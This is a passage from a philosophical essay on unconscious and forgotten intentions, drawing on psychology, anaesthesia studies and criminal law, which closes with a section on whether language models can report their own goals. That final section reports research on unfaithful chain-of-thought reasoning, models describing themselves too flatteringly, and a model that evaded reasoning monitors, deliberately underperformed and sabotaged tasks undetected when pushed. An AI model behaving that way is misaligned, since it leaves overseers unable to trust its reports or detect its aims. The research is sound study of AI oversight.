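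The exact proportion is much less certain. It ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the centres used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways. When patients had both MRI and EEG, the two methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The tests also miss many people who can follow instructions. Of the 112 patients in the study who visibly responded to commands or could speak intelligibly, only 43 (38 per cent) passed. A patient who fails may have lost concentration, fallen asleep or found the task too demanding.

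These patients probably don't have unconscious intentions. They resemble the stroke patient who has lost her language but still knows where she means to go. One of these patients may be fully aware that she is trying to imagine a tennis match, and may badly want to tell someone. She can't report it, but nothing suggests that she couldn't answer the question for herself. Her case is quite different from that of Marta, who can speak but names the wrong aim when asked.

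### Do people interpret themselves?

Paul Grice thought that people know what they have decided, and infer from this what they are going to do. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks they also have to infer what they have decided. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people understand their own thoughts with the same mental system they use to understand other people's. This system has only sensory evidence, which for other people consists of what they say and do and the situation they are in. When people interpret themselves, they can also draw on their mental images, bodily feelings and inner speech. They do this so quickly, and so far outside awareness, that the results feel like something they simply know.

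Suppose a woman at her desk says silently to herself, "I'll ring the dentist at lunchtime." Carruthers denies that this sentence is her decision, though it is natural to think that it is and that she is directly aware of it. His reason is that a decision settles what to do, and a sentence in one's head doesn't settle anything by itself. People say such things to themselves idly, or to try out how they sound. The sentence will lead her to ring the dentist only if she takes it to express a decision and wants to do what she has decided. Either she had already decided and learns this from the sentence, or the sentence leads to an intention through further steps that she isn't aware of. On Carruthers's view, the decision itself isn't conscious in either case.

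If Carruthers is right, all intentions are unconscious, including both the woman's and Marta's. But he counts an intention as conscious only if the person knows of it without interpreting anything. The woman can still tell a colleague that she is busy at lunchtime, look up the number, or change her mind, while Marta can do nothing like this with her aim of seeing Ines. Even Carruthers needs to distinguish people who interpret themselves correctly from people who misinterpret themselves.

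The opposing view is that people can detect their own intentions directly. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a simple monitoring mechanism. When someone has a thought such as "ring the dentist" stored as an intention, the mechanism copies it into the belief "I intend to ring the dentist", without needing evidence or a theory about minds. On this view, people do interpret themselves when they explain what caused a choice, because the mechanism doesn't detect causes. This would explain both the stocking experiment and people's ordinary confidence about their plans.

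Carruthers can reply that the split-brain patient described an aim, not just a cause, and gave no sign that he was guessing. If people normally detected their intentions directly, one might expect him to notice the difference when he had to make one up. This argument isn't conclusive. A witness who only thinks she remembers a face may feel as sure as one who really does, but that doesn't mean the second witness isn't remembering. The patient's case does show that feeling one simply knows one's intention isn't evidence of direct access to it.

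Thoughts without words or images are a harder case for Carruthers. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a device that beeps at random moments and asks them what was in their minds just before each beep. Some report a specific thought but insist that they weren't picturing anything or talking to themselves. Carruthers suggests that they infer these thoughts from their behaviour and surroundings. Someone holding a box of cereal in a supermarket may conclude that she was wondering whether to buy it. This reply is less convincing if her thought had nothing to do with where she was.

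Choice blindness seems to favour Carruthers, because most people accepted a photograph that was misleading evidence about what they had chosen. People also seem to use later events when they estimate W time. But in both cases they are reporting on the past, and someone who detects her present intentions directly might still have to reconstruct her past ones. A fairer test would give a person misleading evidence about her aim while she is still pursuing it. Carruthers should expect her to misreport it at least sometimes, while Nichols and Stich should expect her to get it right as long as the mechanism is working.

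### When a report is good evidence

Whichever theory is correct, a person's report is good evidence of an intention only if it depends on that intention, so that the person would have said something else if they had intended something else. Such a report is *grounded*, meaning that the intention it describes helped to produce it. A report can be true without being grounded. If a woman on a station platform at ten past eight says she means to catch the 8.15, she is very likely right, but a stranger who saw her there could have said the same about her.

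Nisbett and Wilson suggest a way to check for this. Stockbrokers can say roughly how much weight they give to different facts about a company, but they may only be repeating what they learned in training, so researchers should also ask them how much weight a colleague gives to each fact. If those answers predict a broker's judgements equally well, his report about himself adds no information. The same check works for intentions. If the woman on the platform says she is going to let the 8.15 leave without her, and then does, she has told us something no observer could have guessed. Her report might come from direct access or from interpreting her inner speech, but it is clearly better evidence than a guess about a typical commuter.

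Reliability also depends on the question asked. "What are you doing?" is easier to answer correctly than "What are you doing it for?", and both are easier than "What made you choose that?" The split-brain patient knew he was walking, and the shopper knew she was choosing stockings. But the difference between an aim and a cause gives us less reason to trust reports of further aims. If Marta is walking past the house in order to see Ines, then seeing Ines is both her aim and part of what causes her to take that route. When someone asks why she goes that way, she is in a position rather like the shopper's, because she has a respectable explanation ready and no sign that it is wrong.

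Reports are also more reliable when people give them before they know the outcome, and while the intention is still guiding what they do. The questioner shouldn't suggest an answer, and should make it easy to say "I don't know". Even then, what the person does can confirm or undermine the report. Marta never takes the hillier loop, which counts against her report.

A person's failure to mention an intention is evidence that she lacks it only if she would probably have mentioned it if she had it. If an estate agent asks a man whether he is planning to sell his house and he sincerely says no, that is strong evidence, because he could hardly arrange a sale without using the plan in his conscious reasoning. Silence from one of Bodien's patients is almost no evidence, because she can't speak. Marta's denial falls between these cases because she can speak and is being honest, but she can walk past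 a house every evening without having to tell herself what she hopes to find there.

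## What follows when an intention cannot be remembered?

One evening Marta stops outside Ines's house, takes a step towards the gate, and walks on. Her sister sees this from a bus and, a month later, asks what she was going to do. Marta can't remember stopping, which is consistent with at least three explanations. Perhaps she wasn't going to do anything and had only stopped to move her bag to the other shoulder. Perhaps she was about to ring the bell and was unaware of it. Or perhaps she consciously decided to ring it, lost her nerve, and has since forgotten.

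The same problem affects most reports of intentions, because people usually give them after they have acted. Examples include reports of W time, the explanations people gave in the choice blindness experiments, and especially the answers psychologists collect at the end of a goal-priming session.

### The driver who "comes to"

David Armstrong described a long-distance driver who "comes to" with no memory of the last stretch of road. The driver must have seen the road, since he didn't crash, and he presumably steered and braked for good reasons. Armstrong concluded that the driver had perceived the road but lacked introspective consciousness, which is awareness of one's own perceiving and doing. On this reading, if the driver pulled out to pass a lorry, he did so with an intention he wasn't aware of.

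In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett prefers to call a drive that the driver cannot remember "rolling consciousness with swift memory loss". On his account, the driver was conscious of the road all along but forgot each stretch almost at once. If a passenger had asked about a lorry while the driver was passing it, the driver could probably have said something about it.

The gap in his memory can't show which account is right, because both lead us to expect it. Armstrong himself thought that people are unlikely to remember mental activity they weren't aware of at the time.

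In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued, more radically, that over very short times there may be no difference between never having been conscious of something and having been conscious of it and forgotten. One of their examples is an illusion in which a coloured spot flashes on a screen, and then a spot of another colour flashes a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves across and abruptly changes colour halfway. But the brain can't have information about the second colour until the second spot flashes.

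People may have been briefly conscious of two separate flashes before the brain rewrote their memory to include a movement. Or the brain may have held back the experience until it had added the movement, so that they were never conscious of the flashes as separate. *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, a reply to critics, compares rewriting the memory to the work of an Orwellian historian, and faking the experience in advance to a Stalinist show trial.

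Whichever happened, people would describe the spot the same way and remember it the same way. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about which happened. The brain works out the spot's colour, position and movement in different places and at different times, over hundreds of milliseconds. They think there is no further place where the results must arrive to become conscious. Without such a place, nothing makes it true that an experience occurred and was then erased.

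The argument depends on the claim about the brain. It would be weak if it relied only on our inability to tell the difference, since many past events have left no evidence. Someone who thinks that consciousness is a particular kind of brain activity could reject that claim and check whether the activity occurred before the memory changed.

The length of the gap matters too. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that we can sort events into "already observed" and "not yet observed" over longer periods, and the driver cannot remember several minutes. In that time he could have answered questions, sworn at the lorry or decided to stop for coffee. So even if there is no fact about whether one of Libet's students was conscious of an intention a third of a second before moving, there may well be a fact about whether the driver was conscious of his intentions during those minutes.

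Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, tried to test Dennett's ideas on something like the driver's case. They asked 17 people to play a driving game while listening to a recording of *The Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. During 20 minutes of play, they interrupted each person 16 times, with either a light on the screen or a buzzer in the headphones, and asked what the person had been aware of just before. They took Dennett's theory to predict more answers about driving after the light than after the buzzer. There was almost no difference, with 74 of the 128 answers after the light being about driving, compared with 70 of the 127 after the buzzer.

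This hardly refutes Dennett, because a light and a buzzer may be too alike to produce different answers, and people playing a game in a laboratory aren't much like experienced drivers on a familiar route. But interrupting people is a sensible way to separate forgetting from unawareness, because it leaves them much less time to forget. Anaesthetists have used a version of this method with patients who would otherwise seem to have been unaware.

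### Squeezing a hand under anaesthetic

General anaesthesia often includes a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who is awake can't show it. *General Anesthesia* describes a way round this, the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff round the patient's upper arm. This keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still move that hand. The anaesthetist then asks her to squeeze with that hand, and to squeeze twice if she is in pain.

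The anaesthetist Robert Sanders and colleagues used the technique with 260 adults at six sites for *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017). They gave the command once a breathing tube was in the patient's windpipe. Twelve patients (4.6 per cent) responded, and five of them squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything that had happened during it.

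The patients who responded were on average 12 years younger than the others, so Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues tested people aged 18 to 40 in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022). This time 37 of 338 responded (11 per cent). About half of the 37 also signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, though one of the 338 clearly remembered the surgery.

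*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review, cites a much higher rate from a pooled analysis of 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients responded at some point. Most of these studies were of low quality, however, and their results varied widely. The exact rate matters less here than the mismatch between what patients did and what they remembered. If Sanders and his colleagues had relied on what patients said afterwards, they would have found no sign that anyone had intended anything.

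A patient could squeeze in reaction to the sound of a voice, without intending to answer, so Lennertz and colleagues also read out a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. A difference of that size would be fairly unlikely by chance (P = 0.049), but the four responses to nonsense suggest that some of the squeezes meant nothing. The second squeeze is harder to explain as a reaction to sound, because the patient has to understand a question and answer it according to how she feels.

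A sceptic could accept that the patients understood and obeyed, but say that they experienced nothing and so had nothing to remember. The researchers call the state "connected consciousness", but they identify it by the response, which the sceptic thinks can occur without consciousness. The reports of pain count against the sceptic, since it would be odd for someone to signal a pain she didn't feel. Lennertz and colleagues also found that patients who had received anaesthetic continuously before intubation were less likely to respond, as we would expect if the responders were less deeply anaesthetised.

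There is also an independent explanation of why they would forget. The same review, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes experiments in which the anaesthetic etomidate impaired memory in ordinary mice but not in mice that lacked one type of receptor, although it sedated both to about the same degree. So a drug can block memory through a different mechanism from sedation, and a patient might be awake enough to act while unable to form memories. Conversely, people given ketamine can be completely unresponsive and later describe vivid experiences.

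Brain monitors don't reliably distinguish patients who can respond under anaesthesia from those who can't. In the 2017 study, readings before intubation averaged 54 for the patients who responded and 42 for the rest, but the two groups' readings overlapped a great deal. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues report in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* (2017) that patients can respond even while their brain waves show a pattern associated with anaesthesia.

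The most likely explanation of the hand squeezes is therefore that some patients had a conscious intention and kept no memory of it. These intentions were very brief and prompted by someone else, so they tell us little about whether Marta was ever aware of an aim that has lasted for months. But they show that a person who says "I don't remember intending anything" may have had a conscious intention.

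### Blackouts and sleepwalking

A man in an alcoholic blackout is awake, and may argue about politics, pay for a taxi and ring his brother, yet remember none of it the next day. In 1970, Donald Goodwin and colleagues reported an experiment in which ten men, nearly all of them alcoholics, each drank about half a litre of bourbon over roughly four hours. The researchers showed them toys and film scenes, and asked what they remembered of these after two minutes, half an hour and a day. Most of the men could recall the items after two minutes, but half remembered nothing of them after half an hour.

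Two minutes is long enough to form an intention, say what it is and carry it out. If the man announces that he is going to tell his brother what he thinks of him, looks up the number and rings it, his friends have good evidence of a conscious intention. That evidence is just as strong the next morning, when he has forgotten the call. He knew what he was doing, even if drink had made him foolish or cruel.

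Sleepwalkers often remember just as little, but there is more reason to doubt that they intended what they did. Sleepwalking usually begins when a person only partly wakes from deep sleep. Sleepwalkers can open doors and climb stairs, but they tend to respond poorly to other people, and their actions are often unrelated to their plans.

In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people. His lawyers argued that he had been asleep, and the jury acquitted him. He had been on good terms with both victims and had nothing to gain. Someone who believes in unconscious intentions could suggest that he had a hidden wish to kill them, but we can't tell from a single night whether he would have looked for other means if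 the car hadn't started.

The drinker and the sleepwalker have much the same gap in their memories, so the gap can't be our reason for treating them differently. They differ in what they could do at the time. The drinker could, at least sometimes, take in an objection, answer a question and change his mind. Some adult sleepwalkers, however, remember fragments afterwards, such as running from a ceiling that seemed about to fall. They may have had a conscious aim but been badly mistaken about where they were.

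### Can someone remember an unconscious intention?

Suppose that after some months of therapy Marta says, "I remember now. I was going to ring the bell." If she wasn't aware of this intention when she had it, it is unclear how she could be remembering it.

In their 1966 paper "Remembering", C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher showed that a person can remember something without realising it. They imagine a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a detailed picture of a farmyard, including a house and people in particular clothes, and sincerely believes that he has made it all up. His parents recognise it as a place he saw just once, as a child. Martin and Deutscher say that he was remembering the farmyard.

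On their account, seeing the farmyard must also have helped to cause the picture, because the picture might otherwise match the scene by coincidence. It must have done so in the right way, which they explain with another invented case. A man called Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. Later Kent hits his head and loses all memory of the accident, so Gray tells him about it. In time Kent forgets that Gray told him, but he can still repeat the story. His story is accurate and the accident is part of what caused him to tell it, but he doesn't remember the accident, because the details came back to him through Gray. To remember it, he would have to be drawing on a trace that his own experience left and that preserved the details.

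Marta was in Kent's position when her friend showed her the map of her walks. If she really was trying to see Ines, that aim led to the walks, the walks led to the map, and the map led to her belief about the aim. Her belief is then true and partly caused by the aim, but she doesn't remember the aim, just as Kent doesn't remember the accident.

To remember her intention to ring the bell, Marta would need a trace left by the intention itself. The idea of a trace doesn't seem to require that the intention was conscious. The painter isn't an example of remembering something unconscious, though, because he had seen the farmyard perfectly well and was unaware only of *remembering* it. Martin and Deutscher also describe the cause of a memory as a past experience, and Marta had no experience of intending to ring the bell. If we relaxed this requirement for a person's own states of mind, remembering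 an unconscious intention would be possible, but very hard to distinguish from guessing correctly.

She could more easily remember what she felt and did at the time than the intention itself. Perhaps her heart beat faster at the corner, or she looked up to see whether a light was on. She was conscious of these things, and may now infer from them that she was hoping to see Ines. Her opinion is still an inference, but it is worth more than her friend's because nobody else has this evidence.

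Martin and Deutscher also don't count a person as remembering if his past has left him so suggestible that he would accept any story about it. If Marta would have "remembered" wanting to throw a stone through the window if her therapist had suggested it, then she isn't remembering that she wanted to ring the bell, even if she did want to.

Freud describes an ambitious patient who, on his interpretation, remembered an unconscious resolution as something he had seen. The patient was sure he had noticed a book on agoraphobia in a shop window, and he searched for it in catalogues. Freud told him that the book didn't exist, and concluded that he had unconsciously resolved to write it himself because he wanted to become one of Freud's pupils, as a young student had recently done with a book of his own. The only sign of this resolution is the false memory it is supposed to explain, so the patient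 may just have wished that he had written a book. He also seems to have been easily influenced. He had earlier claimed to remember reading an announcement of the student's book before Freud mentioned it, under a different title that he insisted the author had later changed. Freud realised that he had got the title wrong himself, and that the patient had picked up the mistake from him.

Freud was more cautious about a false memory of his own. Writing without his books, he described a scene he remembered from a novel by Alphonse Daudet, in which a poor bookkeeper stops a runaway horse and a great man steps out of the carriage to thank him. When he checked the novel, the scene wasn't there. He decided that it must have been a daydream of his own, perhaps from the time when he walked the streets of Paris alone, longing for a protector. He wrote that the daydream had either never become conscious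 or had been conscious once and then completely forgotten. He didn't decide between the two, and he couldn't have done so from memory.

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether people who remember an intention are recalling a past state of mind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he considers a speaker who is interrupted and can say afterwards what he was going to say. The speaker is certain of it, though he needn't have already thought the whole sentence. He may remember a few details of the moment, but they don't add up to the intention. Wittgenstein compares them to the visible parts of a photograph that is dark except for a hand, a bit of a face and a hat, yet the speaker seems able to "read the darkness". He isn't interpreting the details, because he doesn't stop to consider them.

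If Wittgenstein is right, Marta might truthfully say "I was going to ring the bell" even if she cannot recall thinking of ringing it as she stepped towards the gate. Her failure to remember a conscious thought would then not show that the intention was unconscious. But we believe the interrupted speaker because he can answer straight away and without evidence. A patient who has spent months discussing Ines with a therapist has plenty of evidence, and her "memory" may be a conclusion she has drawn from it.

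Martin and Deutscher could add that the speaker's answer must somehow depend on his state when he was interrupted, since otherwise he would be right only by luck. This is compatible with most of what Wittgenstein says, provided the state needn't be a conscious thought of the whole sentence.

### Forgetting what one meant to do

People can also forget an intention before acting on it. Freud defines an intention as an impulse to act that the person has approved but put off until a suitable occasion. A man with a letter to post puts it in his pocket and thinks about other things, confident that he will remember it when he sees the first letter box. Freud argues that since the intention normally works without the man's attention, lack of attention can't explain why he sometimes walks past the letter box.

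Freud explains this forgetting by a "counter-will", an unacknowledged motive for not doing the thing. When a lover says that he forgot a meeting, the woman replies that he wouldn't have forgotten a year ago, and Freud thinks she is right to draw a conclusion from his forgetting. Freud noticed that, of his own many professional visits, he forgot only those to colleagues and to patients he was treating for free. He also kept forgetting to send congratulations, which he disliked doing because it required him to show more feeling than he had.

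The pattern in Freud's forgotten visits is better evidence than a single lapse, and it is hard to believe that money played no part. But having a motive to stay away doesn't amount to intending to stay away. People remember what matters to them, and the unpaid visits may just have mattered less. Freud began listing the day's visits every morning. If the list was enough to get him to his patients, he probably had no settled intention to avoid them, because someone who did would have lost the list or arrived too late.

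Freud adds that the army treats forgetting an order and neglecting it as the same offence. It will punish a recruit who says he forgot to polish his buttons, though less severely than if he admitted that he found the service disgusting.

### Amnesia in the criminal law

In 1959 Guenther Podola stood trial in London for shooting a detective and claimed to have lost all memory of it. A jury decided that he was pretending. In *R v Podola*, the Court of Criminal Appeal held that even a genuine loss of memory would not have made him unfit for trial, since his mind was otherwise normal. The court was deciding whether Podola could be tried, not whether he had meant to kill. But two years later, in *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland*, Lord Denning cited the case to support a broader rule that forgetting an act afterwards is no defence if the person was conscious when he did it.

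This rule covers many people who commit crimes during a blackout. Drunkenness can be relevant to whether a defendant formed an intention, but in *R v Sheehan* (1975) the English Court of Appeal said that "a drunken intent is nevertheless an intent". A man who cannot remember starting a fight may still have intended to start it.

Automatism is a different defence, because it concerns the defendant's state when he acted. Denning's examples in *Bratty* included reflexes, convulsions, and acts done while concussed or sleepwalking. A defendant may cite amnesia as support, and a supposed sleepwalker who remembered everything would be harder to believe. But the court needs other evidence, such as a history of sleepwalking or a witness to how he behaved. Even with such evidence, courts have reached different results. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal upheld a verdict that a violent sleepwalker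 was not guilty by reason of insanity, while in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Parks's outright acquittal.

These rules don't settle what should happen to someone who had an intention but was never conscious of it. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), on which many US states have based their criminal law, comes closer to an answer. Under the Code, a person acts purposely only if it is his "conscious object" to perform the act or bring about the result. The Code also classes anything a person does because of hypnotic suggestion as involuntary. That would apply to Bernheim's patient with the umbrella, even though he was awake and knew he was opening it.

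Whether someone acted purposely depends on whether the object was conscious at the time. A man who consciously set out to kill his brother acted purposely, even if he has forgotten it by morning. But if he instead kept putting off repairs to the brakes on his brother's car because of a hatred he was unaware of, he did not act purposely in the Code's sense, even if a psychoanalyst could prove that he wanted the car to crash. A jury could still find him criminally negligent if his carelessness was bad enough, because negligence requires only that he missed a serious risk he should have noticed.

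## Can language models report their own goals?

A chatbot will usually say what it is trying to do if someone asks. "I'm trying to help you plan your trip" sounds like the reports that psychologists collect from people, but it may not be the same kind of evidence, because the language model that produces it learned to talk about itself in an unusual way.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. People often say what they intend, so the model learns which aims people claim in which situations. The text also includes much about AI assistants, real and fictional. Developers then train the model to answer as an assistant with a particular name and character, and often to describe itself in particular terms. After this training, it might produce the sentence "I want to be helpful" because something in it is organised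 around being helpful, or only because its training rewarded that sentence.

A model's report can therefore be accurate without being grounded in whatever makes the model act, as the report of the woman on the station platform might have been. The problem is worse with language models, because developers may train a model both to behave in a certain way and to describe that behaviour. To find out whether a report is grounded, researchers need to give a model a preference or a thought that can't be predicted from what people usually say.

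### Describing a behaviour nobody described

In their 2025 paper "Tell me about yourself", Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training, known as fine-tuning, on examples of a particular behaviour. Some models learned to choose risky gambles, and others to write code with security holes. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models often described it correctly when the researchers asked them about themselves. For example, one model that wrote insecure code described its code as insecure.

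So a model can learn a behavior and then describe it without anyone teaching it the description. The answers alone don't show how this happens. The model may be drawing on whatever now makes it choose gambles, or the training may have separately changed its choices and how it talks about itself.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model to tell these possibilities apart. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about some type of thing. Prometheus, for example, might have preferences about a hotel's distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. Each preference has a weight, *p*, between −100 and 100, and the hotel's score is

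*U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅*

where each *x* is the hotel's value on one of the five features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. During training, the model saw pairs of hotels and learned to pick the one with the higher score, but it never saw the weights. Because these were random, Prometheus might like noisy hotels a long way from anywhere, and common sense would be no help. In a separate conversation, where the model couldn't look back at its choices, the researchers asked how heavily it had weighted each feature.

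Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After three times as much training, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. For a long stretch, it was acting on preferences it couldn't describe, much like Marta when she honestly says she doesn't know why she goes that way.

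A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and this one had 64. By the time it reported accurately, it relied on information about the preferences stored five or six layers earlier than before. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the part of the model that puts things into words can only use information that is available early enough. In a smaller model that had failed to learn accurate reporting, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate.

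They then tested directly for a shared cause. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data and chose equally well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. For each model, they measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also did more to restore the other task in the accurate reporters than in the others.

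This is good evidence that some reports are grounded, because it concerns what produces the report as well as whether the report is true. But it can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded, since the two groups' scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Weighing up hotels for Prometheus is also very different from having a goal of one's own. And the ability is fragile, as two smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but, for unknown reasons, tended to report roughly the opposite of the weights they were using.

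### Planting a thought

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as loudness, and added it to a model's activity while the model was processing something else. He told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it detected one. If the model names the concept before writing anything about it, it can't have inferred the concept from its own words.

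Lindsey's best model detected and named the planted thought in about 20 per cent of trials. That rate is low, but too high to be lucky guessing, given how many concepts the model could have named. Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models in their tests never claimed to detect a thought when there was none. Detection worked best when the model answered as the assistant its developers had trained it to be, so it seems to depend largely on that later training.

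A language model can detect a thought without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with large models whose inner workings are open to outsiders. These models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". Such a report combines, in one confident sentence, a grounded claim that something is unusual and a confabulated claim about what it is.

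Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He put an irrelevant word into a model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he also planted the matching concept in the model's activity from before the word appeared, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and might make up a reason for it.

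Unlike most people in the choice blindness experiments, Lindsey's model often rejected what it hadn't chosen, which suggests that it was checking the word against some record of its earlier state. But a forged record made it claim an intention it had never had. The intention was also only to say a single word, so the experiment is closer to Libet's wrist movements than to Marta's walks.

### A theory of AI assistants

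A planted thought is something a model is processing at that moment. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead examines whether models know the tendencies they already have. It uses nine tests, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure and breaking the rules of a job. In one test, a user disputes the model's correct answer, and the researchers count how often the model gives in. They measured this separately for different school and university subjects and asked the model to predict the results. Even a model that couldn't give exact rates might know in which subjects it gives in most.

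Across the nine tests and 12 models, the average correlation between what models predicted about themselves and what they did was 0.04, which is close to zero. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted that model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35.

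This is much like the check that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for stockbrokers, and the models fail it. Their self-descriptions seem to come from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. The theory is somewhat accurate because assistants have a lot in common, but it contains little about the particular model being described.

Asking a model about itself reliably made the answer more flattering. When models had only a description of the situation, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general. The more advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the results can't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the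 training also changed how they behaved, so their self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before the training.

None of this contradicts the earlier experiments. A tendency to give in on one chemistry question in five isn't a state that a model is in at any particular moment, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why models can't simply observe it in themselves. People have the same difficulty. A man may know that he intends to leave at eight tomorrow but have no idea how often he'll be late next month. The study therefore shows that a model's saying "I would never do that" is very little reassurance, but it doesn't show that a model can't report an aim it is pursuing now.

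### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more useful than an explanation given afterward, because the reasoning can affect the answer. But a model may still leave out or misdescribe what influenced its answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of internal processes estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this kind of mismatch to choice blindness. But the model was wrong only about its method, not about what it was trying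 to do.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested written reasoning more directly in their 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to A when given the hint, it had presumably used it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and omitting a hint is different from denying its use. But anyone who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence on the answer.

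The newest systems haven't made this easier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released with the model in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's more detailed document on the model calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

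OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. So the results don't show that Astra is hiding goals of its own, but they do mean that if a goal is missing from its written reasoning, that is weaker evidence that Astra lacks the goal than it would have been for Sol.

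Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra is a looped Transformer, which can run its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning.

### What a model is ready to say

Researchers can also look for thoughts that a model could put into words but hasn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool for this and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the tool finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later on. It does so by calculating, for each layer,

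*J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)*

Here *h* is the activity at that layer and *h_final* is the activity at the last layer, which determines the next word. The fraction measures how much a small change in *h* would change *h_final*. The researchers averaged it over a thousand varied texts so that it would reflect what the model is generally ready to produce, not the peculiarities of any one text. They call the patterns they found the J-space, after the Jacobian, the name for this kind of matrix.

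In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby". To test whether the J-space had a special role, they split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in activity, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely replies in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 5 per cent.

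The model can also use information that isn't available for report. It tracks the length of a line of text so that it can break the next one in the right place, but no number appears in the J-space as it does so. If someone asks how long the line is, the number appears there and the model can report it. In another test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

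The J-space resembles access consciousness in Block's sense, because its contents are available for reasoning as well as for report. The model can report what is in it, and can also hold a concept there on request while copying out an unrelated sentence. The J-space also carries reasoning steps that the model never writes down. When the model works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" becomes active there, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active contents of the J-space left the model able to write fluently and recall facts, but reduced its success at multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

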